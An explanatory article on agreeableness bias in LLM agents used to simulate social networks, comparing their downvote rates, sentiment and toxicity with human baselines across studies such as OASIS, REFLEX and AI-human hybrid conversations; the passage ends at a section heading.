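# Why LLM agents in social media simulations are too polite, and how to get realistic dislikes and anger from them

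## How simulated social networks work and how hostile real ones are

A simulated social network is a program that imitates a platform such as Reddit or X, with language models playing the users. Each simulated user, called an agent, reads posts, likes or dislikes some of them, and occasionally replies. Researchers run hundreds or thousands of agents together to see how rumours spread or how factions form, but the agents tend to be nicer than real users.

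AI agents rarely downvote on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that 0.31% of 13.5 million votes there were downvotes. *A Decade of News Forum Interactions* (Fraxanet, Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 23% of votes were downvotes on the forum of the Austrian newspaper DerStandard, where human readers vote on each other's comments.

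The comparison is loose because nobody built Moltbook to imitate particular people, and its agents pick their own subjects. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) made a closer comparison by having agents with written personas respond to the same Reddit posts that people had discussed. The human threads were the most toxic, followed by those of the persona agents and then Moltbook. Positive sentiment was highest on Moltbook and lowest in the human threads. Agents' tendency to approve, agree and speak kindly more often than the people they stand for is called agreeableness bias.

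### One step of a simulation

Suppose one agent is Marta, 52, a bus driver who posts about fares and football. That description is her persona, which is text at the top of a prompt. Below it, the simulator pastes a memory of the posts Marta has already seen, what she did about them, and the reasons the model gave at the time. It then adds her feed, a handful of posts that a ranking algorithm has selected for her, often with their like counts. The prompt ends with a menu of permitted actions. In *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator built for up to a million agents, the menu has 21 actions, including like, dislike, comment, repost, follow, mute and "do nothing".

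The model outputs the name of an action and a short reason, plus the text if the action is a comment. Ordinary code then carries out the action, for example by adding one to a post's dislike count or recording that one agent now follows another. The ranking algorithm uses the updated records when it builds the next agent's feed. OASIS staggers the agents' activity by giving each one 24 probabilities of being active, one per hour of the day, and it moves its clock forward three minutes at a time.

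Dislikes matter a good deal in this loop, because they can decide what everybody else reads. The Reddit version of OASIS ranks posts by a "hot score" taken from Reddit's published formula:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀) / 45000

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed moment in December 2005. Among posts with more upvotes than downvotes, a post needs ten times the net votes to make up for being 12.5 hours older. When a post has more downvotes than upvotes, the time term becomes negative. For a post from 2026 that term is above 14,000, so the score drops from roughly +14,000 to −14,000, below every post with more upvotes than downvotes. A single downvote is enough to cause this on a new post without upvotes. If agents never downvote, no score ever becomes negative.

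*Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024), which describes another simulator, gives reasons for building one that most of the field shares. Platforms have been cutting off researchers' access to data. Even with data, outsiders can't change the feed algorithm, so they can't separate its effect from what users would have done anyway. In a simulation, researchers can run the same population under two different feeds, or with and without a moderation rule, before anyone tries either on people. But the results are informative only if agents respond to a provocative post roughly as people do, and checking this requires a human baseline, meaning the behaviour of real users in the same setting.

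### Politeness, agreement, sentiment and toxicity

"Too nice" runs together several properties that can come apart. Say somebody posts that the city should scrap its bus lanes. Marta might write:

> Thanks for setting this out. I drive the 14 every morning, though, and I'd never keep to the timetable without the lane, so I'd leave it in.

That is polite, and it disagrees. Another user writes:

> Finally! Only a moron would defend those lanes.

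That one is rude and agrees. Politeness concerns manners, and agreement concerns whose side the reply takes.

Sentiment is how positive or negative the words are, whatever they are about. "Agreed, my commute has been miserable since they painted them" has negative sentiment, but it agrees with the post and insults nobody. Toxicity is narrower than negative sentiment and covers text rude or abusive enough to drive others out of a discussion. So a simulation could match people on toxicity and still have far too much agreement, or match them on agreement but not on toxicity. A reaction is an action without words, such as a like, a downvote or scrolling past. It has no tone, so an agent that always writes politely could still press dislike as often as people do.

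A simulation should distinguish between two kinds of disagreement, criticism and antagonization. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) define criticism as objecting to what opponents do or think while accepting them as legitimate participants. Antagonization portrays them as enemies or treats them with contempt. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Pournaki and Olbrich, both native speakers who know German politics, independently labelled 1,000 German tweets and disagreed on 256.

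### How often people press dislike

Votes are the easiest part of the baseline to measure, because software doesn't have to interpret a downvote. But good data is scarce, because most platforms hide who disliked what or have no dislike button. Besides the DerStandard forum, there are three useful sources. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) uses every vote on the comments of four news sites over about 18 months. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (Candellone, Babul and colleagues, 2025) uses votes on stories at Menéame, a Spanish site similar to Reddit. *Cura* (2023) uses votes from Reddit users who chose to make them public.

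| What people voted on | Negative votes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (users with public votes) | 26% | *Cura* |
| DerStandard comments | 23% | Fraxanet and colleagues |
| CNN comments | 18% | Cheng and colleagues |
| IGN comments (computer games) | 16% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Breitbart comments (political news) | 6% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Allkpop comments (Korean entertainment) | 5% | Cheng and colleagues |
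| Menéame stories on the war in Ukraine | 17% | Candellone and colleagues |
| Menéame stories on politics in general | 8% | Candellone and colleagues |
| Menéame stories on public services | 4% | Candellone and colleagues |

There is no single human rate to aim for, because even on one site, with the same users and buttons, the share is four times as high for a war as for hospitals. Still, the lowest figure in the table is more than ten times Moltbook's. People also downvote when others can see that they did. On DerStandard, any reader can hover over a comment's vote bar to see who voted it down.

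The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the Reddit votes, and much content gets no reaction. About half the comments in Cheng and colleagues' data never received a vote. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) reports that slightly more than half of Reddit comments had a score of one point, which is the author's own vote, and only 5% had a lower score. Downvotes can make up a quarter of all votes and still leave few comments with negative scores. A simulation in which every agent reacts to every post is therefore unrealistic, whatever the tone of the reactions.

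Dislikes also change how the people who receive them behave, and a simulation without dislikes misses this effect. Cheng and colleagues matched pairs of users who had written comments of similar quality, one received well and the other badly. The users whose comments were received badly went on to post more often, write worse posts, and downvote others more.

### How software scores tone, and where it goes wrong

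For written replies somebody has to judge the tone, and with millions of comments that somebody is usually a program.

VADER, a popular free sentiment scorer, is based on a dictionary of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons, each with an average human rating between −4 and +4. The program adds up the ratings in a sentence and applies some rules. "Not" reverses and shrinks a word's rating, capitals and exclamation marks strengthen it, and words after "but" count more than words before it. VADER then converts the sum x to a score between −1 and +1 by computing x / √(x² + 15), so "great", which is rated 3.1, scores 0.62.

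"Oh great, you again" therefore also scores 0.62, clearly positive. Pournaki and Olbrich point out that sentiment tools generally miss hostility expressed as irony, sarcasm or ridicule. If people use sarcasm more than agents do, VADER makes people look friendlier than they are and underestimates the gap between them and the agents.

Toxicity classifiers are neural networks trained to predict the labels that human raters gave to a large number of comments. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably drive people away from the discussion. Toxic-bert, a free model that researchers can run on their own machines, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released. The output is a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 means an estimated 70% chance that a reader would find the comment toxic,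 so it is a poor measure of how vicious the comment is. Researchers must choose the score above which they count a comment as toxic.

Because these models learn which words went with bad labels, they make errors when a word is used for a different purpose. Members of a group sometimes greet each other with a slur that outsiders once used against them. If the word was mostly an insult in the training comments, the greeting gets a high score. The models can also miss contempt expressed without offensive words.

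Perspective is also shutting down. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February. Jigsaw updated the model over the years without version numbers, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, so old results will be hard to check.

The obvious replacement is to ask a large language model whether a comment is toxic, but a model can wrongly flag harmless comments because they contain the word "you". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label news comments that crowd raters had already judged. Among the comments the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku also flagged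 a reply recommending that "you" read an awesome article, but did not flag the same sentence with "they".

This error matters for simulations because people tend to say "you" in replies, and they say it more the deeper the reply is in a thread. Toxicity fell slightly with depth according to the crowd's labels, by 0.12 percentage points per level, but rose by 0.93 points per level according to Haiku's. All seven language models in the test shared the bias to some degree. Anyone who uses such a labeller to compare agents with people could partly be measuring pronouns, and needs human labels on a sample from both groups to check.

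### How much hostility people write, and who writes it

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) made the largest count in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*. They ran Perspective on about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years, and counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6. In news discussions, 6% of comments were toxic on Facebook, 7% on Twitter and YouTube, and 9% on Reddit. The share was 1% in Reddit's science forum. It was higher on Gab (13%) and in the news and politics sections of Voat (19%), both platforms with little or no moderation.

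Human raters find about as much toxicity in comments as classifiers do, which is reassuring given the classifiers' flaws. In Yue and Vance's dataset of 1.25 million news comments, 7.6% were called toxic by at least half of their crowd raters. About 7% looks like a fair baseline for ordinary news discussion.

Other definitions give very different numbers, which is why it is useful to keep the four properties separate. Pournaki and Olbrich estimate that about a third of 17 million tweets on German trending topics antagonized somebody. Their definition includes ridicule and talk of enemies that a toxicity classifier may not flag, and trending topics are more heated than Twitter as a whole. At one online newspaper, *Breaking the News* (2015) found negative sentiment in 75% of the comments and positive sentiment in 14%. An agent population could therefore have a realistic toxicity rate of 7% and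 still be far too cheerful.

Hostility is spread unevenly over users. Avalle and colleagues found that extremely toxic users, whose comments are mostly abuse, make up between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, yet most active users had written at least one toxic comment. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3.1% of active Reddit accounts posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months. "Severe" is a harsher category, with a cut-off of 0.9, and lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raised the share to 33.1%. The 3.1% also wrote a third of everything on the site, toxic or not. So the users who sometimes post severely toxic comments are disproportionately frequent posters, and a simulation that makes every agent equally and mildly rude would miss that.

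LLM agents can be hostile. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found that 31% of 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a site like X with only agents on it, had posted something with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.5. "Humans" were among the most toxic topics. The 31% isn't directly comparable to Reddit's 33.1%, which counts only severe toxicity. The agents also averaged more than 200 posts each, so each had many chances to post something toxic.

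## Why agents almost never press dislike

AI agents rarely downvote on Moltbook, and polite phrasing can't explain that, so something must also affect which action they choose. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice with 12 agents and one comment.

### Twelve votes on library hours

The comment is about extending library hours during exam periods. The agents read it one at a time. Each agent sees the current score, which includes the earlier agents' votes, and then upvotes, downvotes or abstains. Zheng and colleagues varied only the starting score, which was 0, +1 or −1.

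In the paper's detailed example, all 12 agents upvoted the comment whether its score started at 0, 1 or -1, so it finished on 12, 13 or 11. The totals differ only because they include the starting vote.

Zheng and colleagues don't say which model played the agents in this example. They also ran the task five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna. For each of these 40 runs, they compared the share of upvotes after a start of +1 with the share after a start of 0. The shares were exactly equal in 30 runs, higher after the +1 start in five, and lower in five.

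In most runs, nearly all the agents were probably doing the same thing, because exactly equal shares would be much rarer if votes varied from agent to agent. That doesn't prove everybody upvoted, since 12 abstentions would also produce equal shares.

### How people voted in the original experiment

The task copies an experiment on real users from *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), which ran on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a fake upvote, a fake downvote, or no fake vote as a control.

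A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Fake downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but MIT News reports that extra upvotes from other readers outweighed these. Aral's explanation was that people are more sceptical of negative opinions and tend to correct them.

A first upvote led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, fun or general news. So a simulation that shows no effect of the first vote isn't necessarily wrong, because people showed none on some subjects.

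Unanimous upvoting is harder to defend. A 32% increase is possible only if at most 76% of readers upvoted to begin with, because 1.32 times any higher share would exceed 100%. The library agents started at 100%, so a fake upvote could not raise their rate. The fake downvote could have lowered that rate, but the agents ignored it.

The library agents lacked condition sensitivity, which means changing one's action when the circumstances change, as people do. Agents need this as well as the right average, because a simulation could have a realistic number of dislikes but have them on the wrong posts.

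### Models predict better than they act

The model in the library example correctly predicted that a starting upvote leads to more upvotes, but its agents then behaved as if the starting score weren't there.

The same mismatch appears throughout REFLEX, the benchmark that contains the voting task. REFLEX consists of 30 classic social science experiments, and Zheng and colleagues test a model on each one in two ways. In the "knowledge judgment" test, the model reads a description of the experiment and predicts the direction of the result. In the "effect simulation" test, agents play the participants under both conditions, and ordinary code measures how their behavior differed. The agents see only what a participant would see, without the study's title or its expected result.

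A result is aligned if the difference goes in the same direction as in the human study, reversed if it goes the other way, and null if there is no difference. The net directional score is the share of aligned results minus the share of reversed ones. A model scores 1 if all its results are aligned and −1 if all are reversed. Guessing the direction at random would average 0.

GLM-5.3 did best on both tests. Its predictions were 92.0% aligned and 7.3% reversed, for a score of 0.847. Its simulations were 66.0% aligned and 20.7% reversed, for a score of 0.453. The other seven models also predicted much better than they simulated. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 0.800 for prediction and 0.293 for simulation. The most worrying results for researchers who simulate social networks are on the seven tasks about networks, communication and collective intelligence, where the models averaged 0.596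 for prediction and 0.011 for simulation.

Some of the good predictions could come from memory, since these experiments are well known and a model may have read their results. But being given a prediction didn't help the agents much. When Zheng and colleagues put GLM-5.3's own prediction into its agents' prompts, the simulation score rose from 0.453 to 0.520, a difference that could be due to chance.

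The tasks were not impossible either. The researchers had GLM-5.3 write fixed rules for the participants in a single attempt, and simple programs following those rules scored 0.853. The comparison slightly favours the programs, because GLM-5.3 had full information about the simulated environment when it wrote the rules, while the agents had only their own view. Still, GLM-5.3 could write rules that reproduced the human results, but couldn't reproduce them by playing the participants.

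Simulations in REFLEX generally got worse as more steps separated the change from the outcome, for example when an effect had to build up over several rounds. That can't explain the error in the library votes, because Zheng and colleagues put the voting task in the simplest of their four classes, where the agent can see the change directly and one action settles the outcome. The error must come from how each agent decides what to do.

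### From beliefs to actions

Zheng and colleagues describe that decision with a formula:

P(a | m) = Σ ρ(a | z, m) · Q(z | m), summed over all states z

In this formula, m is the condition, such as a starting score of 0 or +1, and a is an action, such as an upvote. A state z is everything about the agent that affects the decision, including its circumstances, beliefs and goals. Q(z | m) is how common that state is under the condition, and ρ(a | z, m) is the probability that somebody in that state takes the action. The formula adds up all the ways to reach an upvote. Some readers upvote because they agree, and others might upvote out of habit even though they disagree.

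The split is useful because two populations can have identical beliefs and still act differently. In the paper's example, people and agents decide whether to cooperate. A quarter of each population believes that cooperation is beneficial under one condition, and three quarters do under the other. People cooperate only if they believe it is beneficial, while the agents always cooperate.

| | People | Agents |
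|---|---|---|
| Cooperation when 1/4 believe in it | 1 × 1/4 + 0 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1 |
| Cooperation when 3/4 believe in it | 1 × 3/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 3/4 | 1 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 1 |
| Effect of the change | 1/2 | 0 |

These agents' beliefs shift as people's do, but their actions stay the same, so a researcher would not find the problem by interviewing them.

Even a partial bias toward cooperating can make the effect much smaller. With two states and the same decision rule in both conditions, the effect equals the difference between the two action probabilities multiplied by the change in belief. Suppose the agents always cooperate when they believe in it and cooperate 80% of the time when they don't. If the change in belief is 1/2, the effect is (1 − 0.8) × 1/2 = 1/10, a fifth of the human effect.

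Random refusals don't fix this either. Agents that cooperated at random half the time would match the human average over the two conditions, but the effect would still be 0. Agents that pressed dislike at random would have the same problem, even if they did so at a realistic rate.

The example proves that matching beliefs isn't enough, but its numbers are invented, so it doesn't measure what went wrong in any simulation. Zheng and colleagues assume that models understand social situations about as well as people do, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't observe beliefs and action rules separately.

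### Was the comment simply a good one?

That leaves two explanations for the library votes. The agents may have upvoted regardless of what they thought, or all 12 may have liked the idea. Zheng and colleagues favour the first explanation, a faulty action rule, and suspect that training models to please users has made them upvote by default.

But longer library hours before exams are hard to object to. The agents' profiles came from a personality survey and contained personality traits, age range and education. Nothing in them would make an agent worry about noisy students or the cost of night staff. If every agent approved of the proposal, they might have upvoted it a lot even if they chose their actions exactly as people do.

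It probably wouldn't have produced 12 out of 12, because people often scroll past a comment without voting. The library agents could abstain, but none did. So they reacted too readily even if their approval was sincere.

To separate the explanations, researchers could repeat the task with a comment that divides people, such as a proposal to close the library at weekends, and give some agents a reason to oppose it. If every agent upvoted that comment, it would be strong evidence of a habit. The published task has only the library-hours comment, so this evidence has to come from other studies.

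### Film ratings without negative reviews

In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate the same film in turn, from 1 to 10, and counted ratings of 6 or more as positive. They chose films released after January 12, 2025, so the models wouldn't have read reviews of them. Some agents had a persona, and some saw the average of the earlier ratings.

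Agents with neither a persona nor earlier ratings were positive by default. For the film *Azzad*, the example plotted for GPT-4o-mini, every rating was positive.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because without personas or earlier ratings, all 100 agents have the same prompt. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among possible outputs, was also set to 0.1, so the model nearly always picks the likeliest one. The 100 ratings are therefore close to 100 copies of a single answer. A rating of 6 also counts as positive, so 100 lukewarm reviews would look the same on the plot as 100 raves. The result does show which way the model leans when it is given no personas or earlier ratings.

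Low randomness can turn a slight preference into a unanimous vote. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to an upvote and 40% to a downvote. Out of 100 agents, about 40 will downvote if each draws at random from those odds, but none will if each takes the most likely action. A similar effect could have contributed to the unanimous library votes, although those agents had different profiles.

The other versions of the film experiment show that the lean toward positive ratings is easy to overcome. When agents had only personas, neither positive nor negative ratings gained a lasting lead. When they had only earlier ratings, whichever side led at the start kept its lead, and another film, *Norma*, kept a stable negative majority. When they had both, a small early lead grew until the minority had almost disappeared.

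So GPT-4o-mini's agents could dislike a film, but they needed either a persona with its own tastes or visible low scores from others. Personas and visible scores are both standard in simulated social networks, so agents there should produce at least some dislikes. This experiment doesn't show whether they produce as many as people do, because Zhong and colleagues didn't compare the share of negative ratings with a human one.

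### Agents that did press dislike

Two simulators from 2024 recorded dislikes, both with versions of Llama 3, which is now an old model.

In OASIS, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor with 3,600 agents and 116,932 real comments from Reddit. Comments that started with a like ended with scores close to those in the human experiment, but comments that started with a dislike ended with clearly lower scores than in the human experiment. The agents tended to follow the first dislike, whereas human readers had countered it with likes.

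This is nearly the opposite of the library result. The agents in OASIS noticed the starting score and reacted too strongly to a bad one. Yang and colleagues report only the average of likes minus dislikes, so a low score could mean that agents disliked these comments more or just that they liked them less. The studies also differ in the model, the comments and the instructions, so it's unclear which of these explains the difference.

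Y Social comes closer to testing contentious subjects. Rossetti and colleagues simulated 100 days of political debate among 1,000 agents, later 2,000, and randomly assigned each one a political leaning, such as Republican, Democrat or anarchist. The researchers reported a "reasonable volume" of dislikes, which they found notable because language models are usually polite.

Rossetti and colleagues plot likes and dislikes over time but don't compare them with real users' votes, so it's hard to know what to make of "reasonable". People's dislikes vary a lot with the subject, as they did on Menéame, so a useful test would check whether agents' dislikes rise in the same proportion when the subject changes. Y Social shows only that agents' dislikes don't stay at zero when agents with opposed politics argue about politics.

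REFLEX itself contains evidence that agents don't avoid all negative actions. In one of its tasks, agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish others by reducing their payoffs, which is more hostile than a downvote. In the example that Zheng and colleagues describe, agents used punishment in every run. By the final round, contributions had fallen to zero without punishment and stood at 56% with it. The direction of the effect matched the human study in about 90% of runs across the eight models.

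Unlike a downvote on a harmless comment, punishment has an obvious purpose under the rules of that game. Together with the film ratings and the political debate, this suggests that agents approve by default and disapprove when the prompt gives them a reason, while people need less of a reason to disapprove.

### What the menu does to the votes

Some dislikes are missing because of how researchers write the list of actions and its instructions, not because of the model's inclinations.

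Some simulations have no dislike button. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation of Twitter/X in which agents could like, comment, repost or follow. These options may match the real platform, but they mean disapproval can only appear in the comments, so a count of reactions will look entirely friendly. The researchers also excluded 1,165 of their 15,000 agents because they took no action in any of 20 feeds. Many real users only read, so excluding these agents makes the simulated population look more responsive than it was.

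Instructions can also determine how often agents take each action. The prompt in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) told agents to "STRONGLY prefer" liking a post over replying to it. A large number of likes in that simulation is evidence that the agents followed the prompt, but weak evidence of how much they approved of the posts.

OASIS and Y Social presented the choice in ways that made dislikes or inaction easier. The OASIS menu described "do nothing" as what a user would want most of the time, and offered dislike for posts that an agent disagreed with or merely found uninteresting. Y Social had no long menu at this step. It prompted an agent that had read a post to "write YES if you like it, NO if you don't, NEUTRAL otherwise", then turned the answer into a reaction. An agent that has to judge every post it reads may dislike more often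 than one that can pick a friendlier action from a list, so part of Y Social's "reasonable volume" could be due to the question.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Zheng and colleagues reran REFLEX with GLM-5.3 and paraphrased only the general instruction that tells agents to play a role. The simulation score ranged from 0.220 with the worst paraphrase to 0.593 with the best, a wider gap than between the best and worst of the eight models. These scores cover all 30 tasks, so we can't tell from them whether any paraphrase changed how the library agents voted.

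Agents may also upvote so often because of the order of the options. If a prompt always lists "upvote" first, an agent that favours the first item on a list will look agreeable. The paraphrasing experiment doesn't rule this out, since it didn't change the options. Researchers could test it by shuffling the options for each agent and replacing "upvote" and "downvote" with neutral labels that the prompt explains. If the upvotes changed with the position or the label, the cause would be how the options are presented.

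The lack of an option to ignore the comment is the only explanation that clearly fails for the library votes, because agents could abstain. It may matter in the film study, where every agent had to give a number. People with no opinion of a film usually don't rate it, but agents with no opinion still had to, and GPT-4o-mini's default rating was positive.

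## How the tone of agents' replies differs from people's

Agents in most simulated networks write comments as well as vote. *AI-human hybrid conversations* offers the closest comparison of their tone with people's. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee had agents reply to Reddit posts that people had already discussed.

### Agents and people on the same Reddit posts

The researchers chose 120 Reddit posts, 30 each about entertainment, gaming, relationships and technology. The posts had 48,315 comments. The data predates ChatGPT, so chatbots probably wrote few of them.

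Each run starts with a post and its first 0, 5, 15 or 25 real comments. An agent reads the thread, picks something to reply to and writes a comment, which the program adds to the thread for the next agent to read. The run ends when the agents have written 15 comments. With four starting points for each of 120 posts, each type of agent wrote 7,200 comments. All agents used GPT-5.2.

The researchers told "generic" agents only to behave like a regular Reddit user. Persona agents also had an age group, a gender and one of 17 writing styles. To find these styles, the researchers grouped real Reddit users by features such as sentence length, slang and swearing. Each persona included five real comments in its style for the model to imitate.

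| Average | People on Reddit | Generic agents | Persona agents | Moltbook agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (VADER, −1 to +1) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 | 68 |
| First-person words per comment | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Similarity in meaning of a thread's comments (1 = same meaning) | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

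In replies to the same posts, generic agents scored 0.080 lower than people on toxicity and 0.156 higher on sentiment. Giving the agents personas shortened their comments to a human length and cut the sentiment gap to 0.081, but the toxicity gap fell only slightly, to 0.073.

A toxicity score estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic. If the classifier is right on average, readers would find about 11 in every 100 human comments toxic and about 3 in every 100 agent comments, which is between a quarter and a third as many.

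VADER's scores depend on length, so the sentiment figures should be read with more caution. A mildly friendly comment whose word ratings total 1 scores 1/√16 = 0.25. A comment twice as long and just as friendly per word totals 2 and scores 2/√19 ≈ 0.46. Generic agents and Moltbook agents wrote at least twice as much as people, so length could explain some of their extra cheerfulness. The gap of 0.081 for persona agents is more reliable because their comments were about as short as people's. Personas may have lowered the sentiment score mainly by making comments shorter.

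Agents picked up the tone of a thread only slightly from reading human comments. Toxicity was 0.012 higher in runs that began with 25 human comments than in runs that began with none, which is about a sixth of the gap between agents and people for both generic and persona agents. Sentiment was 0.074 lower for generic agents and 0.049 lower for persona agents. These sentiment differences are larger shares of the gaps, but both could be due to chance.

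Human threads may get more toxic as they go on, so comparing 15 agent comments with whole human threads, which average about 400, could be unfair. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the first 15 human comments from each thread. Persona agents still scored 0.068 lower on toxicity and 0.073 higher on sentiment. Tone was also almost the same when the researchers raised the share of agents who were women, over 35 or introverts, depending on the subject.

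The cheerful tone isn't limited to GPT-5.2. Moltbook's agents, which run on many different models, write even more cheerfully. But the 485 Moltbook threads match the Reddit threads only in broad subject, and Moltbook's agents often discuss AI memory and identity, which may provoke fewer arguments than a television series does.

The study's main purpose was to see whether agents could improve human discussions. In a second experiment, with 221 students discussing Thanksgiving, the share of posters who got no reply was 63% without agents, 27% with generic agents and 21% with persona agents.

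### Eight models in a chatroom

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Two to eight agents took turns in a chatroom in a fixed order, each writing two or three sentences or staying silent. Of the 50 topics, 30 were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. The rest were lighter, such as how people would cope with a week without technology.

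The human chats came from two existing collections, PersonaChat and TopicalChat. By VADER's scores, every model was more positive than the people in both collections, except that OpenAI's o3 didn't differ detectably from the people in TopicalChat (p = 0.971).

The agents also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. These words were counted with LIWC, a program that measures how often a text uses words from various categories. The counts are a more direct measure of disagreement than the sentiment scores.

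The two models that reason at length before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the other six. Bian and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings rewards a cheerful tone, and that reasoning may make models less likely to default to it. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only two reasoning models, and they also differ from the other six in other ways.

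A model could also match TopicalChat on sentiment and still be far too cheerful for a simulated social network. TopicalChat and PersonaChat both consist of conversations between pairs of strangers whom researchers recruited and paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In TopicalChat they discussed articles and fun facts they had just read, and in PersonaChat they got to know each other while playing made-up characters. They had little reason to insult each other and were probably much more polite than they would be in an argument on Reddit, so the experiment may understate how much agents' tone differs from that of social media users.

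The topics probably shift the comparison in the same direction, because agents spent most of their conversations on debate questions, which should have made them sound more argumentative than people making small talk. But length could shift it the other way. If the paid workers often typed a single sentence, the agents' replies of two or three sentences would get higher VADER scores for the reason given above.

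Bian and colleagues also tested larger groups, of up to 32 agents, but only with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Above five agents, sentiment became more positive as the group grew. They attribute this to agents reinforcing one another's politeness.

But the larger groups also had longer conversations. Groups of up to five stopped after 30 messages, groups of eight after 50, and groups of 32 after 150. Sentiment and the message limit began to rise at the same group size, so longer conversations could be the cause instead of more participants. To separate the two, researchers could give groups of five and groups of 32 the same number of messages.

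### Replies that all disagree

Agents might sound nicer than people only because they disagree less, since people are often rude when they disagree. One way to check is to compare agents' and people's replies using only those that object to something.

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, collected 853 offensive Twitter comments about news articles and one human reply to each. Annotators judged 95.7% of these replies to be counterspeech, meaning they challenged or condemned the offensive comment. The researchers then had language models write counterspeech to the same comments, and annotators sorted the human and GPT-4 replies by strategy.

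| Strategy | Human replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Questioning the comment | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Kind, polite or civil tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |

GPT-4's replies were less than half as likely as people's to be hostile, even though about 95% of them also counted as counterspeech. One generated reply included a proposal to "keep our conversation respectful and productive". So less disagreement can't fully explain the agents' milder tone.

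GPT-4 was also about half as likely as people to use humour or sarcasm. If agents on Reddit posts and in chatrooms are also less sarcastic than people, those studies understate the gap in tone, because VADER handles sarcasm poorly.

The exact percentages are a weak guide to simulations, though. GPT-4 was prompted to write counterspeech without being given the role of a Twitter user. A model may treat this as a request for a constructive answer and be more civil than it would be if it were playing a user. The annotators also often disagreed about which strategy a reply used.

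### Are newer models still too polite?

GPT-4 and the models in the chatroom study are old, and GPT-5.2 is no longer current. Several studies from 2026 test how models imitate people, and some use newer models.

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), simulated users were more polite, hedged more and did more to save face than real users, who were blunter and more emotional, particularly about bad service and late deliveries. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* that replies from the old Gemini 1.0 Pro showed more anger and less joy than those from users of Reddit's science forum, but the signs of their test statistics imply the reverse.

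The most relevant test for social media, *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), scored politeness and disagreement separately. It used OASIS to generate 150 threads in each of eight subject areas and compared them with 150 real Reddit threads on the same subjects. It repeated this with different models, including the fairly recent GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which together give 16 comparisons across the eight subjects.

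The share of agents' replies that openly disagreed was statistically indistinguishable from the human share in eight of the 16 comparisons, but the share of polite comments was indistinguishable in only one. In the threads about mobile phones, for example, both models matched people on disagreement but not on politeness.

A match means only that two statistical tests found no difference, which doesn't prove there was none. The agents in these OASIS threads also replied only to the original post, whereas 46% of real comments answered another comment, so the simulated threads contained no arguments between commenters. Yu and colleagues also found that OASIS agents opened comments with agreement more often than people did, and with direct disagreement less often.

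One example is about trouble signing in to a streaming service. A real user describes a trick for watching on their parents' account, and another writes, "Just get your own subscription!" Given the same post, the agents keep telling one another that they have the same problem and that the app is "being weird again". Their comments are full of complaints, so the sentiment needn't be especially positive, but the agents don't disagree with one another.

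Chakraborty and colleagues found the same uniformity in comments on Reddit posts, with comments in the persona agents' threads about twice as similar in meaning as those in human threads. While testing early personas, the researchers generated 20 comments on the news that Childish Gambino's song "This Is America" entered the charts at number one. Several commenters aren't fans, and one finds the song "kinda weird", but none of them says it is bad or doesn't deserve its place.

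### Agreement without anybody to be polite to

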